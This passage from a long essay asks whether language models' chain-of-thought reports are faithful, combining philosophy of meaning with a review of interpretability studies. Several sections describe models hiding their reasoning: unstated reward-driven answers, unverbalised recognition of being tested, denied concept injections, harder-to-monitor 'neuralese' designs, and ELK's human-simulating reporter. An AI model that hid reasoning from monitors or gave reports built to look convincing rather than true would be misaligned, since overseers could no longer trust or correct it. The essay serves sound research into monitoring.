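The receiver may even be the sender at a later time. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Kate, who often wakes at night and can't remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping the bottle over after she takes the pill. The states are "taken" and "not taken", the signals are the two positions of the bottle, and the receiver is Kate a few hours later. She could have chosen the reverse code, and a visitor who saw the bottle would not know what its position meant.

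A model that reads its own chain of thought is in a similar position, so its later steps could use the words differently from how English speakers do. Andrei Marmor has objected that people don't need conventions with themselves, because they aren't ignorant of their own past behaviour. A model also has some access to its past, since it can usually draw on activations from earlier in the text as well as on the words. *Convention for One* answers that Kate could also have remembered, but that using the bottle is easier and more dependable. Only experiments can settle whether a model's words have private uses of this kind.

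### Interpreting a stranger

W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai!", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker would have said the same thing at the same times if "gavagai" meant an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". A different translation of that phrase can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and still disagree, and that no fact would decide between them.

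This matters little for belief-matching. "Rabbit" and "attached rabbit part" leave a listener with the same beliefs about what is in the field, so by the 2017 measure of Andreas and colleagues they are perfect translations of each other. Content-matching is more exposed. An activation that occurs whenever the model rejects option C might stand for "C is wrong" or for "don't write C". (A similar freedom to relabel affects networks that learn to describe activations.)

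Quine's linguist, however, could use only what speakers do and what they respond to as evidence, while an investigator can also inspect and alter a model's activations. Suppose an activation could stand for either "C is wrong" or "don't write C". The investigator can switch it on and ask the model to list the wrong options. C should appear on the list if the first translation is right and be missing if the second is. Such tests will rule out many translations, though nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

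Davidson took over Quine's scenario and added that whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what they take it to mean and on what they believe. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the resulting circle, in which the interpreter needs to know the person's beliefs to work out what they mean, and vice versa. If a model writes that C is "impossible" when C is only unlikely, it may have misjudged C, or it may use "impossible" loosely.

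Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. To work out what a speaker means, the interpreter holds the speaker's beliefs fixed by assuming that the speaker reasons consistently and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the interpreter may still attribute a false belief when the evidence makes that more reasonable. Several interpretations may fit the evidence, but Davidson thought this no more troubling than having both Fahrenheit and Celsius for temperature.

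Planer and Godfrey-Smith contrast Davidson, who starts from the interpreter, with Grice, who starts from the speaker. Davidson's starting point suits belief-matching, but his method assumes a rational speaker and surroundings that both parties can observe. His principle of charity works best for sentences like "there goes a rabbit", where both people can see the rabbit, and readers can't observe a model's activations in that way. Charity is also risky when judging faithfulness, because a charitable reader fills the gaps in a report with sensible reasoning from the question to the answer. This helps a model that copied the expert's letter as much as one that reasoned.

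Another part of Davidson's work supports the intervention standard. A person may have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that, in his view, only its role in causing the action singles out that reason. A model that has read the note and also found fault with three options has two good reasons to answer B. Both reasons make sense of the answer however carefully a reader interprets the model's sentence, so the reader needs evidence about which one produced it.

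### Four reports of the same event

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." The sentence is true of most people, but a listener will usually gather that the man is a criminal. People ordinarily distinguish lying, which is asserting something you believe to be false, from misleading, which can be done using only true words. Both terms usually suggest an intention to deceive, but we can ask whether a report's words are true, and whether the belief the reader forms is true, without assuming any intention.

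Take the earlier version of the invented case in which the note for B set the model looking for faults in A, C and D. It found some and answered B on the strength of them, but it would have answered C if the note had named C. If it had found no faults, it would have answered something else. Now suppose it gives one of these reports:

1. "The note favoured B, so I looked for faults in the other options and found some." The words are true, and the reader understands that the note mattered.
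2. "I eliminated A, C and D, so the answer is B." The words are true, but the reader concludes that the note didn't matter.
3. "I copied the letter in the note without looking at the options." The words are false, but the reader correctly concludes that the note mattered.
4. "I ignored the note and calculated the answer directly." The words are false, and so is the reader's conclusion.

In the table, the reader trusts the report and wants to predict what the model would answer if the note named C. The last two columns show two interventions. In one, an investigator changes the note to name C. In the other, the investigator suppresses the activations that represent the faults.

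| Report | Content-matching | Belief-matching | Change the note | Suppress the faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True and understood | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. True but misleading | Passes, unless omissions count | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 3. False but leads to the truth | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 4. False and misleading | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the second and third reports get different results under the two standards. The second correctly states that the answer depended on the eliminations, so it passes the test in which the investigator suppresses the faults and the answer changes. When the note changes, it fails only if we count what the report suggests as well as what it states. The third report fails the first test because it wrongly implies that the faults made no difference, but it passes the second because it correctly predicts that the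 answer will follow the note.

The third report also shows that a reader can be right for a bad reason, like the listener who heard "few" in the lever game and pulled the correct lever. The same report would fail the belief-matching standard if this reader wanted to know whether the model had looked at the options at all. Sita's audience, by contrast, formed a true belief about the window because they could see it and so didn't take her words as she intended.

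*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) warns against applying theories that depend on truth, such as Grice's, to systems whose outputs may follow word probabilities. The warning is fair when explaining why a model wrote a sentence, but it applies less to judging whether the sentence is true, since even a thermometer, which has no regard for truth, can give a false reading.

### Does an internal state mean anything by itself?

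So far, content-matching has seemed to have one advantage over belief-matching: its verdict doesn't depend on who reads the report. Someone might object that it still depends on an interpreter. Activations are only numbers, which can be interpreted in many ways, and nothing in them determines which interpretation is correct. Comparing a report with the internal state would therefore mean comparing it with somebody's interpretation of that state.

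Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of an AND-gate, a device whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The 1s and 0s might stand for true and false, high and low voltage, or bright and dim. If we swap the labels, so that every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the same device computes "or".

But the objection rests on looking at the numbers in isolation, which most theories of mental content don't do. Chalmers groups their main principles into two kinds, information and use. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, which for a network might be its training conditions. Under a use principle, a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. For example, suppose a gate is wired into a burglar alarm so that its output is high only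 when a door and a window are both open. Its connections to the house stay the same however an engineer labels the voltages.

Chalmers gives an example where researchers checked both principles. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile, so the activations carried information about the board. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there, which showed that it used this information.

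People have to discover such connections and put them into English, but the content doesn't depend on their doing so. Measles caused spots before any doctor knew what the spots meant. Unlike spots, though, a model's internal state can be mistaken, since it can represent an option as faulty when it isn't. A theory of content has to allow for such errors, and correlation alone doesn't. Some theories therefore appeal to function. On these theories, a state represents the condition under which acting on it has led to success in the past.

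Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute some of this. They point out that causes are everywhere and that most effects don't represent their causes. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its writing could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. The first point is a good reason to require use as well as correlation. The second shows that the weights alone don't fix what words like "bat" refer to, but that is consistent with causal theories, in which reference depends on the history behind the weights. The activations in the invented case are also more directly connected to what they concern, since the options and the note are in the model's own input.

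On interpretivist theories of content, a system's beliefs are whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour would assign to it. Content-matching would then depend on an ideal interpreter, but not on what a particular reader thinks. Chalmers adds that neither information nor use seems able to provide a complete theory of content. Theories based on information work well for perception but badly for abstract ideas like democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

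The choice of theory can change whether a report counts as faithful. Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss an animal whose eyes send the same signal for a nutritious fly and a harmless moving speck. The signal means "fly or speck" if its meaning depends on the information it carries, but "fly" if its meaning depends on what makes the animal's response successful. Suppose a model likewise has an activation that comes on both when C has a fault and when a note favours another option, and that acting on it leads to correct answers only when C has a fault. In the invented case, the note alone switches it on, and the model writes, "I found a fault in C." By the success theory, the model mistakenly represented C as faulty, so its report matches its internal state. By the information theory, the activation meant only that C had a fault or that the note favoured another option, so the model reported more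 than it represented.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith would not choose between these answers, because they think a sign can have several real connections with the world and that it is a mistake to look for a single one that is its meaning. An investigator who accepts this can still apply the content-matching standard, but has to state which connection the test measures.

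## Comparing a report with the model's internal state

To apply the content-matching standard, an investigator measures the same property in the model's activations and in its text, then compares the two. The property has to be narrow because researchers can't read a whole line of reasoning out of a network. They can, however, estimate whether a model has already settled on an answer, or how closely its activations resemble those that unsafe requests produce.

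Investigators have to be selective because a model's internal state is so large. A model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an activation, which is a list of numbers. Qwen3-4B, a small model that appears in two of the studies below, has 36 layers that each produce 2,560 numbers. That makes 92,160 numbers for every token, more than a sentence can state. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* that a network also computes many things in parallel, which may limit how well any chain of thought can describe the process. A content-matching verdict therefore covers only the part of the internal state that the investigator chose to read.

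### When the model settles on an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares when a model settles on an answer with when that answer appears in its chain of thought. The study covers nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems.

A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which answer was taking shape. For each chain of thought, they did the following:

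1. Split the text into steps.
2. At the end of each step, use the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer. Anything above 0.3 counts as commitment.
3. Check whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far.
4. Count the share of steps on which the two readings agree, meaning both yes or both no.

Suppose a chain of thought has ten steps. The activations favour the correct answer from step 3 onward, but the text first gives it in step 10. The activations and the text match at steps 1, 2 and 10, so the score is 30%.

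The average score was 61.9%, and scores depended more on the problems than on the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.4% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on a set of planning problems. A third model solved 98.3% of the planning problems but scored only 32.9%, so its chains of thought were a poor guide to when it had found the answers.

In 58% of the 168,302 mismatches, the probability of the answer had stopped changing while the text continued. Li, Yang and colleagues call these "confabulated steps", but the term refers only to their timing, and the steps may contain nothing false. They seemed to contribute little. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and stopping the chain of thought at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping at a random step.

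A logit lens reading could pick up information that the model contains but never uses. To check, the researchers removed the direction representing the answer from the activations. In 55% of cases in the most affected setting, this changed whether the final answer was right, so the model was using at least some of what the logit lens picked up. That figure comes from only 20 problems and from the removal strength with the largest effect.

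The score can mislead in two ways. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer looks perfectly aligned. It also counts any appearance of the correct answer in the text, so when B is correct, a model that merely lists B among the options is counted as having reached B.

Timing also matters to faithfulness, but only when the text implies an order of events. A person who sees the answer to a puzzle at once can write an honest proof afterward. But in the invented case, "so the answer is B" suggests that the eliminations came first. If the activations favoured B before the model considered any of the other options, that would be evidence that the report is unfaithful.

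*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a way to locate commitment that relies less on interpreting activations. The experimenters stopped each chain of thought at every step and made the model answer immediately, which showed when its answer became final. Since this takes many runs, they then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to find the same point in a single run. They labelled the probe's training data using the model's behaviour, so nobody had to decide what an activation meant. The probe worked across several model families.

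### Following one concept

Li, Damianou and colleagues tracked a single concept using a method they call Concept Walk. They had Qwen3-4B act as a music assistant given playlist requests, some of them hateful or harmful, and measured how strongly it represented each request as unsafe while it reasoned.

They first collected thousands of pairs of similarly worded requests, one safe and one unsafe. Subtracting the average activation for the safe requests from the average for the unsafe ones gave a direction v, which points from safe toward unsafe. They then averaged the activations within each reasoning step s to get a vector h, and computed

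α(s) = cos(h(s), v)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Plotting the cosine at each step shows whether the model's representation of danger grows, persists or fades.

Next, the researchers inserted a fluent but flawed step about halfway through a chain of thought and let the model continue. They called a case "hard" if the final decision changed, as with a request for classic rock tunes, and "easy" if it didn't, as with a request for a bar-crawl playlist. The unsafe signal stayed shifted for several steps in hard cases but moved only briefly in easy ones before returning to its original path.

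Li, Damianou and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was part of the computation in hard cases and mostly decorative in easy ones. That may be right, but they had sorted the cases by whether the decision changed, so a lasting internal change in the hard cases is not very surprising. The two versions of a hard case also contain different text after the insertion, and the activations will partly reflect that text. Few unsafe requests remained after filtering, and the direction v came from the model with its reasoning mode switched off.

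Concept Walk also completes only half of the comparison. The other half would be to rate how dangerous each written step makes the request sound and compare those ratings with the cosines.

### Comparing whole trajectories

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, put the internal and written sides into the same terms. Their method, VERITAS, follows both across the model's layers and across the course of the reasoning:

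1. Feed a question and a finished chain of thought to a model, and record its activations at the end of each sentence and clause.
2. Translate each activation into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens.
3. Divide the chain of thought into five equal phases and average the activations within each. This gives a grid with a cell for every layer in every phase.
4. Count the words in each phase of the written text, and convert the counts into the same coordinates.

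The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ and token t affects the last layer, L, at that token and all later ones. It averages this over ordinary text:

J(ℓ) = E[ Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], summed over t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual conversion to probabilities, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means the activation makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. Unlike the logit lens, which treats an early activation as if it were a final one, the Jacobian lens accounts for how the remaining layers usually change it.

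On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the internal and written trajectories moved more similarly in faithful chains of thought than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the content-matching standard.

But VERITAS uses only the model's internal activations to classify a new chain of thought. The researchers took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, subtracted one group's average activations from the other's in each cell, and kept the five words that best matched the difference. These "anchors" included "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple statistical classifier then judges a new case by where the anchors appear, how strong each one is, and how steadily they change from cell to cell.

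The table gives the results with Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge is a small language model that is given only the text, and each probe reads a single layer.

| Questions | Judge | Better of two probes | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| Algebra | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
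| Logic | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.768 |
| Biomedicine | 0.444 | 0.545 | 0.641 |

VERITAS performs best in every row, and it keeps 88–90% of its accuracy when the researchers train it on one of the last four sets and test it on another. So activations help tell the two groups apart.

Most of these activations come from the wrong model, though. For the last four sets, four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the chains of thought, and Qwen3 only processed the finished text. The classifier there detects how the text affects Qwen3's activations, which can't show what happened inside the model that wrote it. The labels in those sets also come from expert annotators, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that such judgments tend to measure plausibility.

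### Planting a concept

With the methods above, researchers have to infer what an activation represents. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) largely avoided this problem by adding a chosen concept to the model's activations, a technique called concept injection. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it noticed one and what it was about, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

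A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Adding the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

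These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model denies it in 80% of those, a denial still leaves a 44% chance that a concept was there. The true figure is probably a little lower, because in some failed trials the model does report something but names it wrongly. In one failed trial, researchers injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

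Another experiment tested a report closer to the kind that people want from models. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its account of its own intention depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, and a researcher could make that account false by editing the state.

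Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the state must not influence it through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, beyond just having a tendency to say a word such as "bread". The first condition is a content-matching standard and the second is an intervention standard, so concept injection tests both at once. Lindsey grants that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. The experiments also don't support the details that models add, such as a description of an injected thought as "overly intense".

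### What the models detect

Other researchers have repeated the result on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection and no false alarms in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B with the original prompt. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. Training that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others seems to produce the ability to detect injections, but training can also hide it. When the experimenters suppressed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly describes a Qwen model that denies an injection in its written answers even though its internal probabilities register it, so a report can be wrong even when the model has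 the information needed to make it accurate.

Models also notice an injection more easily than they name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts. Across layers, Qwen3-235B detected at most 53.9% of injections and correctly named at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it is. Even the correct names may not come from introspection, since injecting a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" in any case.

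They also found that having no false alarms in trials without an injection does less to rule out false detections than it might seem. Under a strong injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but some of its correct detections probably reflect the same tendency to say yes.

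Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically or just notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large, and often be right without representing anything about itself.

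The report "I detect an injected thought about bread" contains three claims. The evidence that something unusual happened is fairly good. The evidence that the model can tell it was an injection is poor, at least for the open models, and the claim that the thought was about bread is unreliable.

### Does it matter how the model knows?

Under content-matching, a report only has to be accurate, however the model arrived at it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal link. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to that state or mechanism.

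Comșa and Shanahan give two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model writes a poem about elephants and then, describing its creative process, falsely claims to have read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this account to imitation of human writers. In the second, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. The model can't look up the setting, but it can infer it from what it wrote, because a high temperature produces odd sentences. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey's third condition would rule it out, because the temperature influences the model's judgment through the written output.

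*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of the temperature example in which models often reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, even though the temperature was low. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites this result as an example of a self-report relying on cues anyone could use.

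Such a report can be accurate and still tell its reader nothing new.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In these experiments, researchers compute a label from a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to predict the label for new inputs. But a classifier given only the input's raw word vectors, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. Predicting the labels therefore didn't require access to the activations they were computed from.

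### A reporter that tells people what they would have concluded

Training a network to translate activations into plain statements would avoid these indirect tests, but it would require examples of activations with correct translations, which nobody has. People can supply labels only for facts they can check, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why such labels may not be enough.

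"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. A predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore attach a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

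Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| Reporter | Video shows the diamond, and it is there | Video shows the diamond, but a thief has it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "Yes" |

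In the training cases, what people believe is true, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and in those cases nobody can provide a correct label. If the labellers make any mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

The human simulator would be useless to someone who had already watched the video, since it would only repeat their own conclusion. It would also seem trustworthy, because it would never contradict them.

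The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals. One idea was to favour the translator by rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could use the internal state to pick at random among the stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being any truer. Such counterexamples show that a training method could fail, not that it usually would, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case.

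The same ambiguity affects any detector that learns from human verdicts on faithfulness, as VERITAS does on four of its five sets. It may learn to recognise faithful explanations or merely convincing ones, and high accuracy on more of the annotators' verdicts would not show which. The annotators agreed closely with each other, but they may have agreed about which explanations were convincing rather than which were faithful.

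In concept injection, researchers add a known concept to the model's activations, so they can label its internal state without relying on anyone's judgment of an explanation. These labels cover only concepts that researchers already know how to add, and a model that notices an injected concept such as "bread" may still be unable to report why it chose B. Natural language autoencoders don't need labels because they learn from how well they rebuild an activation.

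## Rebuilding the internal state from a description

A chain of thought shows a reader only what the model writes down, and the newest models may be writing down less. In September 2026 the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its model Astra with "recurrent depth", a design that passes activations through some layers more than once before the model writes its next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that such a model can do more in a single step, so it relies less on written notes. People worried about the design called it a step toward "neuralese", which here means unwritten reasoning inside one model, not messages between agents.

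Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that couldn't do much in one step. If so, Astra must still write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. But *astra is hard to monitor*, a post that draws on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor, Sol, and has more control over what its chain of thought contains.

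OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links these two abilities to how developers build and train models in general. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improve this reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on model-written text can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability (how well a reader of a model's outputs can detect a given property of its behaviour), but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The British government's AISI reports a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

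An investigator who wants a report of reasoning that the model never wrote has to get it from the activations.

### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses something and then tries to restore it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a piece of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the technical details of Anthropic's version, which works like this:

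1. Run some text through the target model and record the activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give h to the verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model that receives the activation in place of one word of its prompt. It writes a description z of up to 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer that h came from. It outputs a list of numbers, AR(z).
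4. Measure how far AR(z) is from h.

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average squared distance:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor never sees h or the original text, so anything it gets right about this particular activation has to come through the description.

To report results, the researchers convert the loss into a reconstruction score called the fraction of variance explained:

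FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training the reconstructor is straightforward because it outputs numbers, and each step can move them a little closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement because the words in a description can't be adjusted gradually. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

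The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be English. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 passages that stop at a random point and ask it to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text.

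The researchers also add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It uses the same divergence that measured the gap between two beliefs, but applies it to word choice. Such a penalty usually discourages a model from drifting away from how it wrote at the start.

The warm start alone typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, scores are between 0.6 and 0.8, and the descriptions are still readable, though less well written.

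### Editing a description

Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

To test this, the researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's real activation at the end of the line. About half the time the edit worked, giving endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some completions were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

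Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added numbers may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. (Concept injection had the same problem with "bread".) Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation from the end of the formula and added the difference as before. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding random numbers of the same size. Neither word names a number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the formula. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers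 couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

These edits apply the intervention standard to a description, but they test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. The numbers the researchers add depend on how the reconstructor processes "reward" and "penalty", and they might have been much the same if a person had written both descriptions.

The descriptions are most useful for things that the model leaves out of its own reports. In one Anthropic test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. The figure for real conversations was less than 1%. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs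 usually became rarer, and when they added an "I am being tested" direction to the activations, the signs became more common. They conclude that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion but doesn't show how strong that suspicion is.

### False claims that help

The description of the rabbit couplet also included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such confabulations. For a passage about Korean history, a description referred to a chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

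People can check claims like these against the text, but not the same verbaliser's claims about what the model was planning or suspecting.

A false claim can help the reconstructor rebuild an activation if the claim is on the right topic. For example, a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still indicates that the text concerns Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average, but deleting a false claim on the right topic also worsened it somewhat. The pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

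*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a more extreme case. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that differed only in their warm start. Claude wrote its usual guesses for one and statements that were related to the text but false for the other. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

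They then had another model judge the claims in the resulting descriptions. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text or of the world, which is stricter than "convincing to a reader".

| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement | Claims judged plausible, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

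The autoencoder that started from false statements eventually reconstructed the internal state almost as well as the normal version, but more than 99% of what it wrote was still implausible. In the normal version, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less accurate for other readers.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments may account for most of the reconstructor's success. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder only on that part of the summaries, it reached 0.67. The second is that the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles,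 the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese fishing villages" as a sign of Latin American textiles. The false sentences would then carry information, but only for a reader who knows the pattern.

The result comes from one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for it. Descriptions for larger models are better. Zhang and Turner report that in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 descriptions, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible, although the Opus autoencoder explained less variance than theirs (0.61). Larger models still have the problem, however. Camila Blank and colleagues, whom Denamganaï quotes, tested a 27-billion-parameter model and found that nearly every description contained a claim that its context contradicted, although the descriptions also captured much of what the researchers were looking for.

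Training can remove some kinds of false text. In another of Zhang and Turner's experiments, every warm-start summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement eliminated it within 100 steps. A sentence that appears in every description takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. But training doesn't discourage a falsehood that varies with the text in a way that helps reconstruction.

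### Swapping two words

Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score cannot detect this kind of problem, even in principle. For example, a verbaliser might write only one of two descriptions of the invented case, "followed the note" or "ignored the note", and a reconstructor might turn each into the right activation. The verbaliser could then be modified to swap "followed" and "ignored" just before it writes, and the reconstructor to swap them back just before it reads.

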